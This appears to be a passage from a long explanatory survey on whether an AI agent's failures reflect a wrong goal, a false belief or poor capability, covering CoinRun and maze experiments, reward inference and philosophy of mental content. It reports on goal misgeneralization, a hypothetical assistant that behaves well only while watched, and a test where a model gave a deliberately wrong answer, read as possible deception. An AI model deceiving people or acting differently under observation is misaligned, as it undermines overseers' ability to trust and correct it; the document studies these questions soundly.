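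Agents in the existing experiments don't share one fixed preference. The agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained on yellow lines chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time, so it favoured colour over shape. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape. Whatever plays the part of entrenchment in a network seems to vary with the details of the set-up, so nobody can look it up in advance the way they can look up the history of a word.

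An agent's bias toward one goal can also be stronger than entrenchment in Goodman's account. Goodman's rule drops a hypothesis at the first counterexample and uses entrenchment only to choose among those that remain. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. When the region was larger than a single square, training contained evidence against "go to the corner", because the cheese was not always there. The agents still relied on position until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. An agent may therefore learn the wrong goal even when training distinguishes it from the right one, and the amount of contrary evidence needed to prevent this has to be measured case by case.

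## Can behaviour alone tell a wrong goal from a false belief or bad planning?

Amin and Singh could recover an agent's reward because they assumed that the agent always acts optimally for it. People don't, and trained networks often don't either. Once an observer allows for mistakes, the same steps past a coin could come from an agent that wants something else, one that wants the coin but believes that coins are always at the end of the level, or one that wants the coin but is bad at working out how to reach it.

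### One policy, many planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about an agent when nobody knows how rational it is. They had people in mind, because an AI system might learn what people want by watching them, and people make systematic mistakes.

They divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if the planner produces π when given that reward function, that is, if p(R) = π.

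Suppose an observer knows a person's whole policy π, meaning what she would do in every state of the environment. Watching her for longer would teach the observer nothing new, but the observer still couldn't tell from π which planner and which reward produced it. Any reward function could have produced π, because it could be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

The table applies some of the compatible pairs to an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level.

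| Pair | Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Returns the same policy for any reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and runs right like a wind-up toy |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does in each state, 0 for anything else | It wants to make exactly these moves and makes them perfectly |
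| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It dislikes every move it makes and always picks the worst one |
| (−p, −R) | Any sensible planner, reversed | Any sensible reward, reversed | It wants to avoid the end of the level and plans as if it wanted to get there |

The reversed pair produces the same policy because Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Giving −p the opposite reward cancels the reversal, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The greedy planner, with a reward tailored to the behaviour, and the anti-greedy planner therefore both fit the same run past the coin, although the first describes a fully capable agent with a peculiar goal and the second describes an agent with no ability at all.

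This ambiguity is worse than the ones Amin and Singh described. Rescaling a reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, and an experimenter who can rearrange the maze can identify rewards that behaviour in a single maze doesn't reveal. Moving the coin to more places tells the observer more about the policy, but the observer can still revise every pair in the table to fit the new behaviour.

This ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward lost by not acting as well as possible. Whatever an assistant does on the agent's behalf, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible. The agent's behaviour fits every reward function, so the assistant can't rule that one out.

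*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares the problem with two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data can change how likely one theory is relative to the other, but physicists lose nothing, because they can use either to predict. Rival accounts of what an agent wants also make the same predictions, but how a helper should act depends on which account is true. If the runner wants to reach the end of the level, the helper should clear the way, and if it wants to avoid the end, the helper should block the way.

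### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Most of the pairs in the table look silly, but preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the silly pairs are among the simplest under a general measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

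A program can produce the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, which takes hardly any extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that already contains the policy can also produce any of what they call the degenerate pairs (the first three in the table) with a few more lines. The made-to-measure reward needs only the rule "1 if this is what the policy does, otherwise 0", and the greedy planner needs only a short loop that compares the actions and keeps the best. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Reversing a sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so a person's real reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

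Someone could avoid this result by inventing a language that abbreviates the sensible pair to a single character, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The result therefore assumes a reasonable language, one that can briefly express steps such as "apply the planner" or "reverse the sign". That assumption seems fair, since a language rigged to favour one answer would need to have that answer built in.

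For humans, Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue, without claiming a proof, that the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones. A full description of it would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, so the description would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. In a study of choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after the researchers argued for one of them.

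This further argument may not apply to a game-playing network, for which "a skilled runner that wants the end of the level" could be a short description. But that description also specifies the policy, so an observer can construct the degenerate pairs from it with little added complexity. Simplicity therefore produces at best a tie between the description and those pairs.

To tell a wrong goal from a false belief or bad planning, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour that can't be learned from the behaviour itself. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume noisy rationality, meaning that the agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes slips. In CoinRun, this assumption clearly implies that an agent that takes most coins but misses a few wants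 coins, and that one that runs past nearly every coin doesn't. But it gives the wrong verdict when an agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. For example, if people consistently underestimate how long a job will take, an observer who assumes noisy rationality would conclude that they want to be late.

People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Their result concerns only what an observer can infer from a policy. If engineers write a robot's reward in one file and its search procedure in another, the robot has a definite reward and a definite planner, even though someone who only watches it move couldn't recover them. A network trained end to end doesn't come with such files.

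### When every failure becomes a goal failure

Koch and Langosco made a similar point about safety researchers' terminology. In a note published on the same day as their first account of the CoinRun experiments, they examined a definition of the behavioural objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from unlimited data. On that definition, an agent's capabilities carry over to new situations if it still does well on its behavioural objective there.

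Behaviour alone can't distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief or bad planning if we infer the goal by assuming that the agent acts perfectly. The sphere-visiting agent, for example, got stuck near the top of the map when its view was upside down. Under this assumption, we would conclude that it wanted to be stuck there and did extremely well. No agent could then lack the ability to achieve its own goal, because the goal would just restate whatever the agent does.

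An observer might instead judge ability by the goal that the designers rewarded. By that standard, the stuck agent was clearly incapable, but its behavioural objective also differs from the rewarded one. The same is true of any agent too weak to do the task, so every capability failure also counts as a goal failure. Whichever standard the observer picks, capability failures no longer form a separate class.

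Koch and Langosco considered two fixes. The first is to correct for the agent's biases when inferring its goal. This would bring the inferred goal closer to what the agent was trying to do, but someone would have to decide which oddities are biases and which are unusual preferences. The second is to use only the behaviour seen in training, but many goals fit that behaviour, so the result would be little help in predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. They added that someone who knew what an agent would do in every possible situation would already know whether it was safe, without asking about its goal. Inferring a goal is useful when it lets people predict new behaviour from a limited record, which a goal that restates the complete record can't do.

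They kept the distinction anyway, as the two ends of their spectrum, which leaves the cases in the middle to judgement.

In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, participants offered three diagnoses of an image classifier's mislabelling of a panda, though nobody disagreed about what the classifier did. One attributed the error to a lack of ability, arguing that an image classifier has no inner objective to get wrong. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of objective. A third suggested that, if the classifier didn't lack ability, the fault lay in the training objective. The network had learned to rely on features that reduce error on the training set but break down when someone tampers with the image, and nothing in the training had discouraged it from doing so.

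The example of the robot that plans by searching is stronger because the engineers know the reward. Such robots often start from a rough guess at a path and improve it a little at a time, so on a hard task they fail unless the first guess is fairly good. The commenter who offered the example observed that someone who assumes the robot plans perfectly and works backwards from its movements will infer a different reward from the one the engineers put in. The conclusion that the robot has a wrong goal is false, and anyone with access to the code can check this.

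Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone, without further assumptions, isn't enough to divide a policy into a planner and a reward. This doesn't rule out separating ability from goal, because in practice people have other information, such as what happens after some extra training or a different prompt.

This answer is right about most everyday cases, but the extra evidence also relies on assumptions. When a little training repairs a failure, it may have redirected an ability the agent already had, supplied a missing skill, or changed both the goal and the skill. Researchers tend to conclude that it redirected an existing ability. Armstrong and colleagues gave their CoinRun agent 100,000 steps of extra training that rewarded it for getting the coin, which might have made it care about coins or taught it to spot them in unfamiliar places. The small amount of training favours a change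 in goal only if spotting coins is harder to learn than caring about them. Tests that intervene on the agent's internal workings may need weaker assumptions.

### Why beliefs and desires come as a pair

A false belief can look like a wrong goal even when the planning is perfect. Suppose a woman leaves home with an umbrella. A neighbour might conclude that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. But she might also expect sunshine and want some shade, or intend to return the umbrella to a friend. The belief that it will rain doesn't predict that she takes an umbrella either, because someone who enjoys getting wet would leave it at home. Her action is evidence about a combination of belief and desire, and almost any belief is compatible with it given a suitable desire.

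Several philosophers of mind have argued that an interpreter must attribute beliefs and desires together. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter who starts from nothing can make progress only by assuming that the other person is largely consistent and largely right about the world, which philosophers call the principle of charity. David Lewis thought that everyday psychology defines beliefs and desires by how they jointly cause actions, so neither can be defined without the other. He too required the interpreter to look for the beliefs and desires that the person ought to have, given the life she has led. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance also starts with what a system ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predicts that it will act accordingly.

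Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms. Applied to CoinRun, it suggests that the agent should notice a coin in plain view, and that it must not want the coin, because it runs past it. The first step is weak because it relies on what a person would notice, and a network trained on a few thousand kinds of picture may notice quite different things.

### Probability times value

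Different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent sees something off its path that may be a coin. It makes a detour only if the probability that the object is a coin, multiplied by the value it places on a coin, is greater than the effort of the detour, measured in the same units. A doubtful agent puts the probability at 0.1 and values a coin at 10. A confident agent is certain that the object is a coin and values a coin at 1. The product is 1 for both, so both make any detour that takes less than 1 unit of effort and refuse any that takes more, and an experimenter cannot tell them apart by varying the effort.

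Now suppose the detour carries a penalty of 2 and the object really is a coin. Both agents skip it. If the designers also value a coin at 10, the doubtful agent has the goal they intended but a false belief, because it failed to recognise the coin. The confident agent recognised the coin but valued it too little, so it has a wrong goal. Both agents make the same choices about detours, so those choices can't distinguish the false belief from the wrong goal.

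The same trade is possible in any decision in which the value of an outcome may depend on the circumstances. Call the possible circumstances states. Let P(s) be the agent's probability for state s, and let u(x, s) be the value, or utility, that it places on outcome x in that state. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks each option a, which leads to outcome a(s) in state s, by the sum

Σ P(s) × u(a(s), s)

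over all states. Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state. Multiply every probability by k(s) and divide every utility by k(s). The two changes cancel in each term of the sum. The new probabilities may no longer add up to 1, so divide them all by their total, Z. Every option's score is then the old score divided by Z, and since Z is the same for every option, the ranking stays the same. An agent with the new beliefs and values makes every choice that the old one would have made.

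In CoinRun, two agents with different beliefs and different values could make the same choices. Suppose the coin is either in the middle of the level or at the end, and an agent has time to visit only one of the two places. The first agent gives the middle a probability of 0.2 and the end 0.8, and it values a coin at 1 in either place. Its expected values are 0.2 and 0.8, so it goes to the end. We can build a second agent by multiplying the first agent's probability for the middle by 4 and dividing its value for a coin there by 4. The probabilities are now 0.8 and 0.8, and dividing them by their sum, 1.6, makes each 0.5. The second agent values a coin in the middle at 0.25 and a coin at the end at 1, so its expected values are 0.125 and 0.5. These are the first agent's expected values divided by 1.6, so it also goes to the end. The two agents will agree on every other choice as well, provided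 that the second gives everything that happens when the coin is in the middle, effort included, a quarter of the weight that the first gives it.

Training with the coin always at the end could produce either agent. One has learned a false generalisation about where coins are, and the other has no belief about where they are but mainly values coins at the end.

An observer can choose between the two explanations by assuming that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state, which economists call state-independent utility. This rules out the agent that values a coin at 0.25 in one place and 1 in the other, leaving only the agent with the mistaken generalisation. Leonard Savage's method of deriving a person's probabilities from her choices depends on an assumption of this kind. The same assumption resolves the detour example. If a coin in the hand is worth as much to the agent as a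 coin at the end of a detour, the observer can offer a coin that the agent recognises for certain and measure how much it will give up to have it. The doubtful agent will give up as much as 10, and the confident agent at most 1.

The assumption that a thing's value doesn't depend on the circumstances is often reasonable for money and food, but an umbrella is worth more when it rains. Choices can't confirm the assumption in the CoinRun example, because the agent that violates it makes the same choices as one that satisfies it. The assumption is especially doubtful for a trained network, since the worry about goal misgeneralization is that the network may have come to value a coin in one place and not in another.

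One participant in an online discussion of AI goals described an AI that sets out to make water, learns that some water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and from then on makes only that kind. One could say that its goal changed, or that its goal stayed the same and it changed its mind about which substance the goal referred to. The participant thought the distinction might be arbitrary, because a coherent agent acts on probability times utility, and an outsider may be unable to separate the two factors. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to correct the AI, since evidence can change a mistaken belief about water but may have no effect on a preference for the heavier kind.

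### How people infer both at once

People seem to separate beliefs from desires with little effort. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) built a computer model of how people do this. People watched a character walk through a simple scene with two parking lots, where up to three kinds of food truck might be parked, and then judged which food the character preferred and which trucks it had expected to find. In one case, the character can see a Korean truck but walks on to look at the other lot. Most viewers would conclude that it prefers some other food and thinks that food might be there.

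The model treats the character as a rational agent that updates its beliefs by what it sees and gets what it wants with the least effort. It then uses the rules of probability to work out which combinations of beliefs and desires would make the observed walk likely. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to infer percepts, meaning what the character could see from each point on its way, together with beliefs and desires. Psychologists use *mentalizing* to mean explaining what someone does by their mental states.

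This joint inference works because the scene gives observers information that the detour example left out. They can see how far apart the lots are and what is in the character's line of sight, and there are only a few foods it could prefer. After looking, the character may also turn back to the Korean truck, which shows that the food it hoped for wasn't there and that Korean was its next choice. A single detour would still leave open whether the character strongly wanted a particular food but doubted it would be there, or mildly wanted it and was nearly sure it would be.

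*Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, a psychology paper on why some people read others better, describes the model as successful at least in constrained environments with few possible beliefs and desires. Success here means that the model's judgements resemble people's. The character in the scene is a drawing, so it has no real beliefs for the model or the viewers to get right. The paper proposes that people also draw on an idea of what kind of mind they are dealing with, and that this narrows down the likely beliefs and desires and explains why two people can read the same act differently. If so, the verdict on an AI agent will depend partly on whether the observer thinks of it as something like an animal, a person or a machine.

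An attempt to train a network for the same task shows how much information the inference needs. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 destinations of six types. All the destinations were open, but a pedestrian might believe that some were closed. Each pedestrian first picked a type of place according to fixed preferences, then picked a destination of that type that it believed was open, and walked there by a nearly shortest route. The network learned to infer preferences from ten earlier trips, and false beliefs from how five recent trips differed from those. If a pedestrian has stopped going to a place, it probably believes that the place is closed.

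That inference is sound in the simulated town because preferences there never change. In a real town, the pedestrian might just have grown tired of the place. Doering and colleagues say that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, and that they could train and check their network only because the simulation gave them the true beliefs and preferences. They don't claim that behaviour alone would have been enough. They also note that without such labels, which real records of people's movements lack, nobody can tell a system that infers beliefs from one that has learned a pattern merely correlated with beliefs.

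### Trying to do what someone wants

A wrong goal and a false belief can lead to the same behaviour, and this also affects how alignment is defined. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because he is trying to get what she wants.

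Under this definition, a wrong target can be redescribed as a false belief. An observer who sees only the shopping might conclude that the assistant's goal is to get apples, which would be the wrong goal. If his goal is described as "whatever my employer wants", the goal is right but his belief about fruit is wrong. One can also describe the CoinRun agent as trying to please its designers and having concluded from 100,000 levels that they want it to reach the end. Its behaviour doesn't rule this out, but the description assumes that a network that maps pictures to button presses has an idea of its designers, which it had no use for.

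The employer can easily test an assistant who understands speech by telling him that she prefers oranges. If he was trying to please her, he will buy oranges next time, and if he just wants apples, he may not. This is good evidence in ordinary life, but an assistant who wanted apples and expected to lose his job for buying them would also switch to oranges, at least while she was watching.

Christiano granted that the definition was very imprecise and that nobody was sure how to apply words such as "motive" to an AI system. One commenter asked about an AI that uses a fixed procedure to work out what its user wants and usually gets it right, but misses one thing the user cares about deeply. This error could be a mistake by an aligned AI or a slightly wrong goal, and the commenter didn't see how to draw the line across the wide range of possible errors. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*,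 liked separating motivation from competence because he thought an AI that was trying to help would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe, whatever mistakes it made. Wei Dai replied that this moves urgent problems to the competence side, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. An AI that means well but is wrong about what is good for people might do a great deal of damage.

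### When goals and beliefs are both unknown

An observer who already knows what an agent wants or what it believes can often resolve these ambiguities. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Biologists are fairly sure that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has a comparable list of drives for a language model and that its beliefs are also uncertain, so an observer has to infer both from its actions.

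Smith and colleagues define deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. Calling a model's statement deceptive therefore requires knowing both what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. In one test, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 model a multiple-choice question about viruses, saying that a correct answer would help him build a biological weapon and that he wanted only a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, as if to mislead him, and then added that it had chosen its answer to disrupt his plan. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably torn between refusing and following the format, and chose a wrong letter as a compromise. But they note that one could also argue that Gemma wanted to deceive him and was unable to suppress the disclaimer, which a larger model might have done. On that reading, the disclaimer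 was a capability failure.

A model's beliefs also shift with the text in front of it. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, another Google model, that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get it to drop the claim. They think the instruction more likely changed what the model believed about itself than made it lie, though a researcher could call "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini gives its real name in other conversations. Simple obedience seems a weaker explanation, because telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen, or to be an obviously fictional character, did not have the same effect. When prompts gave it a more theatrical role, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini as soon as they told it that it could stop playing a role.

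Some of this uncertainty may exist because there is no fact to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about which of these he believes. They don't conclude that beliefs are meaningless, since some attributions clearly predict better than others, but this does limit how exact an answer anyone can expect.

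Another difficulty is that a model that only converses takes no actions apart from making statements. The most convincing evidence that a person is lying is that they act against what they claim to believe, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we can't tell which statement it would act on. Smith and colleagues suggest studying systems that can take actions, such as coding agents, because their actions might contradict their statements. They expect this to ease the conceptual problem, but warn that behaviour outside staged tests is often at least as hard to label, because more explanations fit it.

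## When an agent goes for a lookalike, has it misperceived its target or aimed at the wrong one?

Biologists are fairly sure that a frog wants to eat, but that doesn't settle what it takes its prey to be. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that a frog chooses its food only by size and movement, so it will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, yet leap at any moving object the size of an insect or a worm. A frog will therefore snap at a small dark pellet thrown past it just as it snaps at a fly.

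The frog might have mistaken the pellet for food. If so, it was after the right thing but its perception failed, which makes the snap a capability failure. Or it might have correctly seen a small, dark, moving thing and gone after that. In that case it pursued something that usually, but not always, goes with food, which looks more like a goal failure.

### What the frog's brain state is about

Some state of the frog's brain comes between the sight of the pellet and the snap. Philosophers call what such a state is about its content. Peter Schulte and Karen Neander's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys attempts to explain what gives a state its content. The content determines what counts as a mistake. An earlier edition of the entry gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat.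 She is mistaken because her state is about cats, and the paper isn't one.

On the simplest theory, a state is about whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor objected that this leaves no room for mistakes. If the crumpled paper can cause her state, then the state was about "a cat or some crumpled paper" all along, and she was right. By the same reasoning, the frog's state is about "a fly or a pellet". Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Anyone who infers an agent's goal from everything it does faces the same problem.

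Most of the theories in the survey allow for error by appealing to functions. On the usual account, a body part's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing, so a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood even if it can no longer do so. Fred Dretske proposed that a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating, so a state can be wrong by failing to perform that function.

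Dretske found a case in which this proposal gives no answer. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their death. The magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. They indicate the sediment by indicating the field, so selection for one was also selection for the other.

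Fodor made a similar point about the frog. If all the flies in its habitat were small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things were flies, then snapping at flies was exactly as useful to its ancestors as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Fodor argued that we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way. In CoinRun training, the coin was likewise always at the end of the level, so reaching one meant reaching the other.

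Defenders of functions reply that selection depends on causes. A heart pumps and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is its function. This rules out side effects like the noise, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because both features of its prey mattered. The detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and eating them fed it.

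Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander pick out different links in this chain. Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, here the one that shoots out the tongue. On the past occasions that explain why frogs still have that system, it worked because there was food where the tongue landed, so she concludes that the state is about frog food. Neander looks at the system that produces the state. The nutritional value of a fly has no effect on a frog's eye, so natural selection can't have favoured the eye for responding to it. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and on her theory the state is about those.

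| Theory | What the frog's state is about | The frog that snaps at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| A state is about its causes | A fly, a pellet or anything else that sets it off | Has seen correctly, as it always does |
| Dretske's first proposal | No definite answer | Has neither clearly erred nor clearly seen correctly |
| Millikan | Frog food | Has mistaken the pellet for food |
| Manolo Martínez | A fly | Has mistaken the pellet for a fly |
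| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Has correctly seen its size, colour and movement but mistaken it for food |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | Has seen correctly and gone after something that isn't food |

Neander's theory allows for other mistakes. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and she counts that as misrepresentation.

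Millikan's theory has trouble explaining why the frog's state is about food and not something more specific. An infected fly did nothing for the frog's ancestors, and neither did a fly with a crow standing next to it. Critics argue that her theory should therefore make the state about uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information of that kind. Neander also argues that her own theory fits the way vision scientists explain seeing, which is that the brain represents an object's surface features before any hidden ones. Others choose a theory by how well it makes sense of an animal's behaviour, and "food" does better by that test, since an animal has an obvious reason to want food.

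Choosing a theory therefore depends partly on what one wants to explain. Daniel Dennett and Karl Bergman are content to leave the frog's case open. Dennett thinks the indeterminacy does no harm, and Bergman thinks it resembles the vagueness of ordinary words and need not spread to human beliefs. Frances Egan was more pessimistic. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she wrote that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out contents as precise as those we ordinarily assume.

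Even a correct theory of what the frog sees would leave open what it wants. Schulte and Neander remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* that philosophers have written much more about belief-like states than about desire-like ones. David Papineau, an exception, holds that the content of a desire is the effect for which past selection favoured it, which in the frog's case would presumably be getting food. Combined with Neander's theory of seeing, this gives a third description of the snap. The frog sees the pellet correctly and wants food, but wrongly treats the pellet as a sign of food, much as a CoinRun agent might falsely assume that coins are always at the end of the level. But this description requires the frog's seeing and wanting to be distinct enough for there to be a step between them where the error can occur. Papineau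 once doubted that creatures without separate beliefs and desires have states with definite contents, though he later gave up that view.

### The yellow gem and the red line

The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line poses a similar puzzle. They placed the line at random in each maze, so the agent could not learn to rely on position, which had misled their CoinRun and cheese-seeking agents. In tests with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

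Their verdict of goal misgeneralization holds only if the designers wanted lines. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran an earlier version of the experiment with different objects in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. That agent trained on a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise almost always went to the star, which they called undesirable if the agent was supposed to collect gems. Both agents followed yellow, but going to a gem counted as the failure in the later version and would have been the right choice in the earlier one, because the designers had a different shape in mind.

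Anyone judging the later agent can choose from at least three targets. If the target was the line, the agent went to the wrong object, which was a goal failure if it could see the line. If the target was anything yellow, the agent succeeded. The target might also have been whatever is rewarded. Only a yellow line had brought reward in training, and the test had none, so the agent's past rewards favoured neither object. If the designers then decide to reward the red line, the agent guessed wrong about which object is rewarded, which is closer to a false belief than to a wrong goal.

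### What the agents were detecting

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to reproduce the result and examined the pictures the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64. They found that shrinking made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. In some of the original tests, then, the agent may have gone to the gem because the line was missing from its picture.

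To remove this problem, they redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible and used small mazes without dead ends. The first agent they trained on a yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. An agent heading for one object steps on another by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of tests as a full preference for it. Most agents strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference, although they found their way through the maze just as well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

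Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain these differences by how the network receives colour. It takes in a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so a yellow line appears in two of the grids, and an agent needs only one of them to find it. The grid it comes to rely on is arbitrary and can change with the seed. An agent that relies on the red grid will find a yellow gem there but not a pure green line.

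Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea by replacing the patterned backgrounds with black and having new agents, again trained on a yellow line, choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. Agents that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if they relied on the green grid. The correlation was weaker than the researchers had expected (R² = 0.56, so one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

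"The agent prefers colour to shape" was therefore a misleading summary of the original result. Of 512 agents trained in a further run on a white line, which appears in all three grids, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If these networks followed colour, as the yellow-line agents seemed to show, most should have preferred the white gem. A better explanation is that a yellow line still appears in two of those three grids.

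This finding is a more exact version of the frog's problem. A red line on a black background does not appear in the green grid. We might describe an agent that relies on that grid as going to the gem because it failed to see the line, or equally as looking for things that are bright in green and finding one.

Several philosophers in the frog debate count learning as a kind of selection, so one can apply their theories to the network. Millikan would look at what had to be present for the agent's behaviour to succeed in training, which was the yellow line. By her standard, the agent that goes to the gem has mistaken it for that line. Neander would look at what the agent's detector came to respond to, which for some agents is an object with plenty of green in it. She would say these agents see the gem correctly but pursue a poor cue.

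Neander's approach explains the results better. The same object earned the reward for all 100 agents, so Millikan's approach gives them all the same content, which can't explain why some prefer a green line to a yellow gem while others prefer the gem. Neander's approach ties content to what an agent's detector responds to, which varies between agents as their choices do. Millikan distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it, so she could accept that the detectors' responses explain the choices and still maintain that every agent was looking for a yellow line. But then the content wouldn't help predict what an agent does next, and prediction is the main reason for attributing a goal to it.

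### Wanting a thing and wanting its sign

A man looking for his friend in a crowd may head for a red coat because she is wearing one. If he finds a stranger in the coat, he keeps looking, whereas a man who wants red coats would stop. The two behave alike until they reach the coat. They differ because the first man has other ways of recognising his friend, such as her face and voice, and can use these to tell that the wearer is someone else. He treats the coat as evidence of where she is, so he would change course if he learned that it was misleading.

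The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, that has no such second check. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or red flowers. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only because it kept the kimu away from them. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state represents that there are fewer snorf that way. Pietroski thinks it represents red. He points out that these kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among snorf, and might not recognise a snorf in front of them. On Millikan's account, a kimu that walks up to the flag is mistaken about where safety lies, whereas Pietroski's account implies that it knows what it is looking at and gets what it wants.

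Pietroski's description seems better here because nothing in a kimu could ever correct the sign. The same consideration led Dretske to revise his theory. He argued that a creature has states with a definite content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Two ways are not enough, because if the bacteria could also sense light, one could still describe their state as being about "magnetic north or reduced light". The same is true of the maze agents that used two grids, since "bright in red or bright in green" describes what they respond to without mentioning a line. Barry Loewer objected that every creature's list of cues is complete once it dies and stops learning. Dretske's requirement also seems to deny definite contents to innate perception, and he later dropped it as a general rule.

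Tyler Burge proposed a different requirement, that a system must have perceptual constancy before we credit it with representing things at all. Perceptual constancy is what lets a person see a plate as round even from an angle that makes its image on the eye an ellipse. Burge thinks that without some mechanism of this kind, describing a system as representing things explains nothing more than describing its simple responses would. The maze network has a little constancy, since it could find its target anywhere in a maze and against different backgrounds. But its treatment of colour seems to follow raw pixel values, and the CoinRun agent, which also worked from pixels, lost its abilities when the contrast changed.

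In a network this simple, there is therefore little basis for distinguishing between misperceiving a line and wanting the wrong thing. Its training never required a second way of recognising a line, so it probably has no state that stands for the line apart from the one that responds to its appearance. The agent that may have learned something about shape could be an exception, and larger networks with several ways of recognising an object could be closer to the man in the crowd. For the ordinary maze agent, both diagnoses even lead to the same treatment, which is to train it on lines of many colours, with gems that bring no reward.

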